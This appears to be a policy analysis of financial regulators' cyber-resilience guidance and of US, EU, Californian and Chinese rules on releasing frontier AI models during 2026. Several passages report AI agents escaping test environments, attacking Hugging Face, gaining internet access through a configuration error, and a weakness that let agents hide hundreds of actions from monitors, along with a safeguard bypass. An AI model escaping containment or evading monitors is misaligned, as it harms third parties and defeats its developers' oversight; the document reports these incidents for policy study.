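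Firms reported 38 cyber incidents to the FCA in October, the second-highest monthly total in five years, according to The Paypers' *FCA, BoE, and PRA issue cyber resilience guidance* (2026). That was 52 per cent more than in May 2025, the previous peak of the past 18 months, which implies 25 incidents that month. A monthly total this small can jump by chance or because firms report more readily, and it does not show how many attackers used AI. In the Bank and FCA's autumn survey, 88 per cent of firms thought that frontier models' cyber abilities would have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

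The draft makes a firm's board accountable for cyber governance. Directors should see regular figures on unpatched flaws, accounts with special access and suppliers' cyber risks, according to A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026). They should also decide how large a backlog to accept. The protection measures cover critical technology, customer data and access controls. For detection, the regulators want monitoring that is proportionate to the risk and covers a broad range of threats.

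The expectations on response cover decisions that firms may have to make before they know all the facts. Suppose a bank discovers at two o'clock on a Sunday morning that an intruder is using an account that its payment software needs. Blocking the account stops the intruder, but it also stops payments, perhaps for longer than the bank's impact tolerance, the maximum disruption it has set for an important service. Waiting until Monday for a full investigation could be worse, because AI agents can steal passwords and try them across many systems at once. The draft expects firms to have clear authority for such decisions, so the bank has to name somebody who can make them on a Sunday. It also expects firms to assess the risks of taking core systems offline.

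Firms would assess their own defences using the Cyber Assessment Framework of the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security. The framework lists outcomes an organisation should achieve and indicators for judging whether it has achieved them. Unlike the FSB's twelve practices, it gives supervisors a common standard for assessing firms. Banks can achieve the same outcome in different ways, so the framework doesn't produce a simple ranking.

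The consultation clarifies existing rules and adds none. Firms can comment until 26 February 2027, after which the Bank and the PRA will issue the text as a supervisory statement and the FCA will issue it as guidance. They intend to use it when they supervise firms and enforce those rules. Senior managers, for example, must take reasonable steps to control their part of the business. In an earlier case, the PRA found that a manager had failed to do so because he relied on a supplier's assurances that were partly statements of intent. A manager who ignored the finished guidance would find it hard to show that they had taken reasonable steps.

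The regulators put their advice on AI in a separate paper that sets no expectations. They want to update it often and keep the main guidance technology-neutral. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) reports that the regulators believe attackers now need less time to exploit a newly discovered flaw.

| Authority | Instrument | Binding force | Date |
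|---|---|---|---|
| ECB | Letter asking 110 banks for action plans | Rests on existing duties under DORA, with no scheduled penalty | Plans due 31 October 2026 |
| Bank of England, PRA and FCA | Draft guidance on cyber risk | Explains existing rules | Comments due 26 February 2027 |
| Bank of England, PRA and FCA | Paper on AI and cyber risk | None | Updated from time to time |
| Bank of England, PRA and FCA | Rules on reporting incidents and dependence on suppliers | Binding | In force from 18 March 2027 |
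| Federal Reserve | Speech by Michelle Bowman | None | No deadline |

The British reporting rules are the only new binding requirement in the table, and regulators had been working on them since 2024, long before Mythos. According to Linklaters' *UK firms given one year to prepare* (2026), firms will have to report operational incidents and their dependence on outside suppliers. The reports should fill some of the data gaps that the FSB complained about in 2025.

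### Recovery from bare metal

Under the draft guidance, firms should also be able to rebuild critical systems on empty machines, without relying on backups that an attacker may have tampered with. Bailey also wanted this capability, known as bare-metal recovery.

A bank normally recovers by copying its latest backup, including programs, back onto its servers. This works after a fire or a failed update. But if an intruder got in weeks ago, the backup may contain the intruder's software, and restoring it would let the intruder back in. In an October 2025 paper on good practice, British regulators had already described banks' use of "immutable" backups, which nobody can change or delete. *Bolstering resilience*, a summary by the accounting firm MHA, lists them alongside bare-metal recovery in a clean environment. A bank needs both, because an immutable backup preserves whatever the bank put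 into it, including any malicious software.

Suppose a bank finds on 14 April that an attacker controls its payment system, and that the first signs date from 3 March, 42 days earlier. It disconnects the system and warns the banks and payment operators it deals with. Its engineers set up empty machines on a separate network, with new administrator accounts because the attacker may have stolen the old passwords. They check the digital signatures on the makers' original copies of the operating system and programs, install them, and fix the flaw that let the attacker in. They have to restore the log-in system first because everything else depends on it. A bank without an accurate list of its software will discover at this stage what it has left out.

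The bank has to take customers' balances from a backup, because no software maker can supply them, and it must copy the records without the programs. The last copy it can trust is from before 3 March. If the bank handles 2 million payments a day, it has to re-enter 84 million, using records held by other banks and payment operators. At 1,000 a second, that takes more than 23 hours. If one payment in 10,000 doesn't match, staff must look into 8,400 cases, which takes 700 hours of work at five minutes each.

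A bank can do much of this in advance. If it checked its balances against outside records every week and locked away a copy, it would have at most seven days of payments to re-enter, which would take less than four hours. It still has to show other banks that the new system is clean before they reconnect.

The bank may also decide to restore the most important payments first. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and PRA joint publication effective practices cyber response and recovery* (2025), the most advanced firms set their tolerance for disruption by the value and volume of what they cannot process, as well as by time. For such a bank, processing the largest payments on the first day counts as progress, even if restoring the whole service takes a week.

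Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said on 15 October that banks could no longer assume they would keep attackers out. She wanted bare-metal options for core services "end-to-end across the financial system". Channel NewsAsia's *Banks need 'bare metal' recovery in face of AI risks* explained the term as an independent system that takes over when the main one fails. That describes a standby, which is quicker than a rebuild. But the bank has to pay to keep it running and up to date, and if it uses the same software as the main system, the same flaw may disable both.

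### Cloud companies and AI developers

Many banks would need a cloud company to supply the clean machines. If an attack hit 20 banks at once, all of them might ask the same company on the same day. The rules on critical third parties let regulators look into problems like this.

In Britain, a designated supplier must manage the risks to its critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Banks remain responsible for their choice of suppliers. The regulators are still deciding who pays for the oversight. Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reported that the regulators had asked for views by 19 January 2027, along with income figures from suppliers that think they are likely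 to be designated.

Under DORA, the European authorities jointly oversee the suppliers they name as critical. They can demand information, inspect a supplier and recommend changes. If the supplier refuses, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using the service. Such an order might harm a bank that has no substitute more than it harms the supplier, which makes the threat less credible. The reach of the regime is also uncertain because the list includes some of the suppliers' EU subsidiaries, whose parent companies are often American. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that control over cloud companies could be limited.

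Supplier failures are common even without AI attacks. EU financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA* (2026). About 29 per cent came from failures at suppliers, and about 10 per cent were cyber incidents. In October 2026 a Google Cloud outage disrupted financial firms in Europe for several hours, and a Microsoft outage in November lasted 24 hours.

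The EU's list of 19 suppliers includes no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, according to UA.News' *EU may extend financial oversight to AI companies*. The FCA's *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services* lists the four companies that the British Treasury designated in July, and none of them is a specialist AI developer either. Google develops frontier models, but both regimes cover it as a seller of cloud services. At a meeting in Paris on 2 December, Marc Andries, who leads the joint oversight under DORA, said AI developers would probably meet the criteria as banks used their models more, though he gave no date. Patricia Dunne of the Central Bank of Ireland thought their inclusion was only a matter of time.

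Until then, European supervisors reach AI developers through the banks that buy their services. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* (2026) explains that a statement by the three EU supervisory authorities on 31 July put no new duties on developers. But DORA requires banks' contracts with technology suppliers to include terms such as notice of incidents, rights to inspect and help with moving to another supplier. If the service supports a critical function, the supplier may also have to take part in simulated attacks. A developer that wants banks as customers has to accept these terms, and any resulting security improvements could also protect its other customers. However, the terms cover the service the bank buys and give the bank no say over when the developer releases its next model.

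At the Paris meeting, Denis Beau of the Bank of France suggested that regulators might one day set deadlines for installing security updates, according to Таралеж's *Доставчици на изкуствен интелект може да попаднат под финансов надзор в ЕС*. A&O Shearman reports that attackers can now use AI to turn a new update into a working attack within hours. If a bank takes 30 days to install an update, a 10-day limit would cut the time it is exposed by about two thirds, while a one-day limit would cut it much further but leave hardly any time for testing.

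Deadlines for installing updates don't help when a criminal finds a flaw before the software's maker does, because there is no update to install. A bank can then only limit the damage and recover. Rules on releasing models could give the maker time to find the flaw first, so work on resilience cannot replace them. But resilience also protects banks against models that release rules would not stop, such as stolen models or open-weight models from countries without such rules. Supervisors therefore have good reason to press banks on recovery whatever governments decide about release, even though banks and their customers will bear most of the cost.

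## June to October 2026: national release rules and the White House accord

By the autumn of 2026, the United States, the EU, California and China all had some kind of rules for AI developers. Only China required official clearance before a launch, and its checks dealt mostly with what a chatbot may write.

### The American executive order

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June, the day after the FSB's Plenary met in London. The order gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work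 with officials to choose those partners.

The order sets no penalty for a developer that declines and expressly does not authorise a licence or permit requirement. An earlier draft proposed 90 days of access. According to The Washington Times (2026), the industry feared that a longer window would delay products or prevent companies from sharing models with allied countries' testers.

The US Treasury, an FSB member, shares responsibility for this framework, so in this case a financial authority has a say on release. The NSA's director, however, decides which models are covered. The Treasury also leads a new clearinghouse where AI companies and critical infrastructure operators can coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

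Officials presented the finished framework to the leading AI companies on 4 August but did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither condition was clearly defined. Companies submit models that are nearly ready to launch, and their own staff may have only limited access during the review. This restricts a company's internal use of an unreleased model for a few weeks but does not affect tests the company ran earlier.

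Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework, even though they lag the best closed ones by only a few months.

### How Washington stopped a release anyway

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5. An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the government had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. When that failed, it sent a letter requiring an export licence for any foreign national to use either model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy them, according to Reuters (2026).

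Reddie (2026) recounts in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a researcher at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the demonstration it had seen showed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find too. Lutnick's letter gave no details of the concern, so outsiders could not judge who was right.

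The legal basis is also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that companies had relied on three Commerce opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, to treat remote use of software as something other than an export. A bill before Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the department may not have had that power in June. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. A Commerce official later told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that none needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

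The Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restriction on 26 June. On the same day, OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 only to customers the government had cleared. In *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI sent officials the names of customers and received feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). The general release of GPT-5.6 followed in July.

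OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, but the government had just taken a competitor's models off the market. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, described the result as an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Hoefer (2026) warned in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that such one-off decisions can build up until they function like a rule, without the public consultation a rule normally requires.

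### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to use for AI.) The companies agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
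2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Because the controls apply during training, they cover the stage at which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The accord would have been stronger if it had specified what companies must do before a launch. The wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) commits companies to fix the issues they identify, but lets them decide what counts as an issue and whether to fix it before release.

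Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties or means of enforcement, and it does not settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The signatories accepted only that it might make sense to turn the measures into law over time.

Trump then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. In October it announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. "Must" seems premature, because the task force's charter proposes only to examine whether reporting should be a legal duty, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The task force's report, which will also cover risks to financial services,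 is due in 120 days, around February 2027.

### Binding rules in the EU, California and China

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The term is broader here than in finance and covers large-scale harm to things such as public health, safety or security. The law presumes that a model has such risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

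The Commission's AI Office checks compliance and can evaluate models itself. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But developers do not need its approval to launch a model, so a dangerous one could be on sale for weeks while officials gather evidence. The Act also exempts most research and testing done before a model reaches the market, which probably leaves out much of what went wrong in July.

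California's frontier AI law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, a summary of their risk assessments. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage.

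No Californian official examines a model before its release. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, or 0.0025 per cent of a $40 billion turnover. California's law probably works mainly by putting a company's promises on record, so that employees, investors and prosecutors can compare them with its conduct.

China's rules on generative AI date from 2023. A company that offers a chatbot to the mainland public generally has to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The agency can have a service suspended. The assessment focuses on banned political content, discrimination, privacy and similar matters. The rules exempt companies that develop models without offering them to the public in China, so a developer may be able to publish an open-weight model for users abroad without the assessment or registration.

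| Rule | Before release | Who checks | Penalty | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Developer may give the government up to 30 days' access | NSA and other officials | None | No |
| US export controls | Developer needs a licence if Commerce sends it a letter | Commerce Department | Civil and criminal penalties | Yes, on a disputed legal basis |
| White House accord | No specific step | Company staff, outside auditor and board committee | None | Only if the company decides to |
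| EU AI Act | Developer notifies the Commission, tests the model and reduces risks | AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No approval needed, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |
| California's frontier AI law | Developer publishes its safety plan and risk summary | No official in advance | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
| China's generative AI rules | Developer completes a security assessment and registers | Cyberspace Administration | Fines or suspension | Yes, for public services in mainland China |

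### The block on British tests

Britain has no law on releasing frontier models. AISI tests them before release because developers allow it, and in late September 2026 the White House asked developers to stop allowing this. The administration reasoned that the developers are American and that safety checks should happen in the United States first, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The companies reportedly did not object. Anthropic stopped AISI from reviewing its new Mythos 5.1, as LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reported.

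The White House lifted the block in October after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, who confirmed the change on 12 October. Narayan was confident that AISI could test the latest models. But when Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

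AISI is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, yet a request from another government was enough to block its access. This matters for financial stability because the Bank of England relied on AISI's results when it assessed frontier AI in July. If the block had lasted, then until each model was released the Bank would have had to depend on the developers' own figures or on whatever the United States chose to share. After release, AISI could have tested the model as a customer, but attackers might have had access by then.

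The risk of leaks and AISI's own incident in July gave some reason for caution, but a shared rule on containing models during tests would have dealt with that danger without excluding a whole country.

A British law requiring tests before release would help only partly. Britain could ban the sale of untested models, but it could not make an American company hand over a model against Washington's wishes. If the company stayed out of the British market, criminals could still use the model from abroad while British banks went without it.

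### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had made public nearly four months earlier. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already got out, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

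The two claims rest on general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, perhaps partly because the frontier AI law narrowly defines the incidents that developers must report. Several categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and a break-in at a software company may cause none of these.

California wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works and take away any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted a million misled customers, the penalty would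 be $2.5 billion for each defendant. A developer cannot know in advance which figure to expect, so penalties of this kind are a poor guide to how much it should spend on safety.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. The court has not ruled on any of the allegations.

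One of the state's objections, that OpenAI removes safeguards from models during experiments, will be hard to assess because testers often have to do this to find out what a model can do, and AISI did the same. The better question is whether OpenAI contained the models well enough once the safeguards were off. If the court orders specific improvements, they could prevent future escapes at OpenAI, but they would not bind its competitors. The lawsuit may still influence those competitors, since any of them could be sued next.

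### One release in three cities

Suppose a developer in San Francisco plans to put a closed model on general release on 1 June 2027. Its customers include banks in London, Frankfurt and Singapore.

During training, the developer realises that the model will pass the EU's threshold and notifies the Commission. The developer doesn't need any authority's approval to run a test in March. If the model's agents escape during that test and attack another company, California's attorney general can then sue, and prosecutors can investigate whether a crime was committed.

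On 11 April the developer voluntarily offers the model to the US government for 30 days. On 11 May it gives the model to trusted partners so they can start repairing their software. US officials help choose those partners and may leave out all three foreign banks. AISI can test the model at this stage if the developer is willing and the US government doesn't object.

On 1 June the developer launches the model and publishes the summary that California requires. British and Singaporean authorities have no general power to approve or refuse the model. The Bank of England, the European Central Bank and the Monetary Authority of Singapore can restrict only how the banks they supervise use it.

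Suppose that on 10 June a researcher finds a way around the safeguards. The Commerce Department could try to cut off all three banks that day, as it did with Anthropic's customers. The Commission could require the developer to withdraw the model in the EU, probably after some discussion. The Frankfurt bank would then lose access, but the banks in London and Singapore would keep it, as would a criminal outside the EU who wanted to attack the Frankfurt bank.

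If that criminal succeeded, the victims would have to report sooner than the developer. A bank in Singapore must tell its supervisor within an hour of discovering a severe incident. Under DORA, the Frankfurt bank must report within four hours of classifying an incident as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. California usually gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A supervisor could therefore learn of the attack from a bank two weeks before the developer had to tell California that its model was involved, and no rule requires California to pass the developer's report on to Singapore.

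### Whether existing law is enough

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, believes existing law is sufficient. This view is most convincing for the EU, which already has duties written for frontier models, a body that can examine those models, and substantial fines. The Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026, so it would be sensible to use them before writing new rules. New legislation could also take years, while models change every few months.

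Elsewhere, governments used older laws. The US Commerce Department took two models offline within hours, and California went to court without waiting for a statute on escaped agents. Hacking is already a crime, with or without AI, and in his June order Trump told prosecutors to prioritize such cases.

But these tools mostly work late or unpredictably. A conviction does not restore a bank's records, and the June export order cut off defenders too. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) argued that, unless the government considers broader safety rules, Commerce may have to use one-off, private orders. Even the EU's law leaves most pre-release testing to the developer, and the Commission cannot withdraw a model outside the EU.

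In June, Anthropic declined a request to pause and stopped only when the government ordered it to. Two weeks later OpenAI agreed to a similar request. Companies probably cooperate more readily when they believe the government can compel them, though two cases prove little and OpenAI may have had other reasons. The voluntary accord carries no such threat, so a company that finds a costly problem the week before a launch would break no law by going ahead. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute.

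Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, criticised the unpublished August framework as "de facto licensing" and arbitrary. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, also objected to its secrecy. Congress is considering the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight in a civilian-led federal framework and require independent evaluation, according to Nolan and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A law that made the criteria public would let foreign supervisors see what the American review covers. At present, a supervisor in Frankfurt can find out whether a model has been reviewed only if the developer or the US government is willing to disclose it.

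## August to November 2026: pauses, competition and the pressure to release

Between August and October 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training some of its most capable models to fix its security. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down, and the leaders of three competitors publicly agreed. These events suggest it is only partly true that developers gain by releasing early and will not wait unless governments make them, as most arguments for release rules assume.

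### Reasons to hurry

OpenAI's revenue grew from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second, but its operating loss grew faster, from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, according to 刘 (2026) in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. The second-quarter loss was about $1.84 for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was above $11.5 billion, and some of OpenAI's shareholders were disappointed that OpenAI had not done more to catch up. A company with losses of this size depends on investors, who want to see new products. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the industry was also borrowing heavily to build data centres.

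Anthropic had its own reasons to hurry. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. A long safety delay just before the sale could lower the share price.

The two companies launched models close together in April (Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5) and again in June (Fable 5 and GPT-5.6). This timing is consistent with a race, but companies with similar methods and budgets might also finish models at about the same time without reacting to each other.

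People inside the companies are better witnesses. In a January passage from *The Adolescence of Technology*, quoted by Lockwood, Amodei wrote that the commercial race would make it increasingly hard to focus on the risk of AI acting on its own, and that he saw legislation as the only solution. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports similar concerns from two Anthropic employees who resigned around September. Jacob Coxon said that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control", and Jon Benton said that AI companies were underinvesting in safety. People who resign in protest are not typical of the staff, but they have seen how their employer makes decisions.

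Developers can also change their safety thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which they promise extra precautions, because they write the thresholds themselves. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Lawfare quotes another conditional promise, in which a market-leading developer expects to slow down or pause if others at the frontier verifiably do the same. Both statements show that developers expect competitors' behaviour to affect how careful they can be, though neither proves that a company has lowered its standards to keep up.

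### OpenAI's two pauses

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the break-in at Hugging Face and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability in the company's safety framework.

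OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold even after the two-week pause, and the stricter security caused significant costs and delays to its research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Monitoring alone added about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. If the monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff now have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should stop the activity.

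These repairs were not enough. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training again (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had meanwhile set teams of its own agents to break out of their restricted environments, and some found ways to do it.

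The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a compression tool that popular web software uses. An attacker could have exploited it to run programs on other people's systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Brotli's developers have since released a fixed version, so the pause also protected organisations unconnected to OpenAI.

刘 reported that some people online suspected the August pause was marketing, or that AI companies would use safety as an excuse for training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders cannot easily rule this out, but the security problems were real. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI has also had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised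 activity by its agents, which is unlikely to help its marketing.

The pauses are weaker evidence about release because they applied to training. Altman said in August that he still expected to launch a new model soon and that the pause would affect later ones. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, gives more direct evidence. It says that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and that its new requirements slow releases. GPT-6.2 Astra was available that month, so the wait was probably short.

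Anthropic's record is mixed too. It gave up sales by restricting Mythos Preview in April, but in June it declined the US government's request to pause.

### Amodei's essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helped build the next generation of AI, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a large group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Amodei sees unreleased models, but no public test can confirm his forecast. He thought an extra year or two of safety work would greatly reduce the risk.

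His plan, published on 12 September, has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access to its systems, much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, and they report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

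Amodei compared the first step to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the firms they oversee. The comparison is only partly right, because these evaluators, unlike bank supervisors, could not order changes.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own but made the second depend on its competitors. The first step requires desks and laptops for evaluators, while the second would slow Anthropic's progress and could lose it customers. Amodei wrote that a coordinated strategy would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". His essay is therefore good evidence that Anthropic feels the pressure to keep up, even though he argues for resisting it.

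Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Amodei the same day, and Altman said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. He also told Fortune that taking OpenAI public in 2026 would be "ill-advised" given the safety concerns, according to IBTimes' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. He may have given up little, since the company's chief financial officer had told staff in August that a listing could come as early as 2027. Musk also had an interest in supporting Amodei, because Anthropic rents data centre capacity from him.

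Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubted that the industry should police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race. A general slowdown is more attractive to a company in front than to one trying to catch up, which may be one reason support was uneven. In August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* had already contrasted the two companies' speeds.

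Support also came from beyond the chief executives with shares to sell. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no developer had solved safety well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared standards (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

### A game with two developers

A simple game shows why developers might all want to slow down and still not do it. Two developers, A and B, each have a new model and can release it now or wait until banks and software companies have made repairs. In the table, the first number in each pair is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, and only their relative size matters.

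| | B waits | B ships |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A ships | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by shipping and 3 by waiting. If B ships, A gets 2 by shipping and 1 by waiting. A therefore does better by shipping whatever B does, and the same is true of B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both ship and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both waited.

Now suppose A's country imposes a penalty of 2 for shipping early. If B waits, A gets 4 − 2 = 2 by shipping and 3 by waiting. If B ships, A gets 2 − 2 = 0 by shipping and 1 by waiting. A therefore waits in either case. B faces no penalty and ships, so B gets 4 and A gets 1, which is less than the 2 A got without any rule. Banks gain little, because a criminal can use B's model.

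The technology investor David Sacks made roughly this argument against an American approval agency, which he called "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He said the agency would put the United States at a disadvantage because China would not adopt the same limits, Fortune (2026) reported. However, if B's country imposes the same penalty, B waits too, and both developers get 3. Neither incurs the penalty, because neither releases early. A developer that opposes a rule only in its own country could therefore sensibly support the same rule in both.

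The penalty could also come from lawsuits, lost customers or attacks on the developer's own systems. If each developer expects these to cost it more than 1 when it releases early, it will wait without a government rule. For example, a 10 per cent chance of an incident that costs the developer 12 is an expected cost of 1.2, so it waits. If the chance is 5 per cent, the expected cost is 0.6, so it releases early.

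OpenAI's pauses make sense in these terms, because after July it had good reason to raise its estimate of what an escaped agent could cost it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has since opened an investigation into several leading AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The investigation and California's lawsuit could together raise the expected cost further.

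But a developer counts only the costs it will have to pay itself. Suppose an early release earns the developer 1 and causes expected damage of 8, mostly to banks and their customers. If the developer pays a tenth of that damage, its cost is 0.8, so it releases the model. If courts made it pay a quarter, its cost would be 2 and it would wait. Stricter liability could therefore partly substitute for a release rule, provided that victims can prove which model the attacker used.

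Among other things, the game leaves out that real developers meet again every few months, which makes cooperation easier. Suppose each developer waits until the other ships early, then ships early in every later round. A developer that ships early while the other waits gains 1 now (4 instead of 3) but loses 1 in each later round (2 instead of 3). If it values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, the later losses are worth *d*/(1 − *d*) today, which is more than the gain when *d* is more than one half. A developer that cares enough about the future would then keep waiting even without a penalty.

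This works only if each developer can see what the other is doing, which is a strong argument for Amodei's evaluators. It also fails if a developer believes its next model will put it permanently ahead, because later rounds then matter much less to it. That belief becomes more plausible the faster AI helps to build better AI.

There are also more than two developers, and one that refuses to wait can undermine an agreement among the rest. Developers seldom have to choose between releasing a model to everyone and withholding it completely. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos to selected companies first. The payoffs leave out everyone except the developers, including defenders who lose when a developer waits. The British banks that spent the spring without Mythos would have preferred an earlier release, at least to them.

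### Antitrust law

Developers that agree with each other to delay releasing models may be breaking American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition. A joint delay means customers get better models later.

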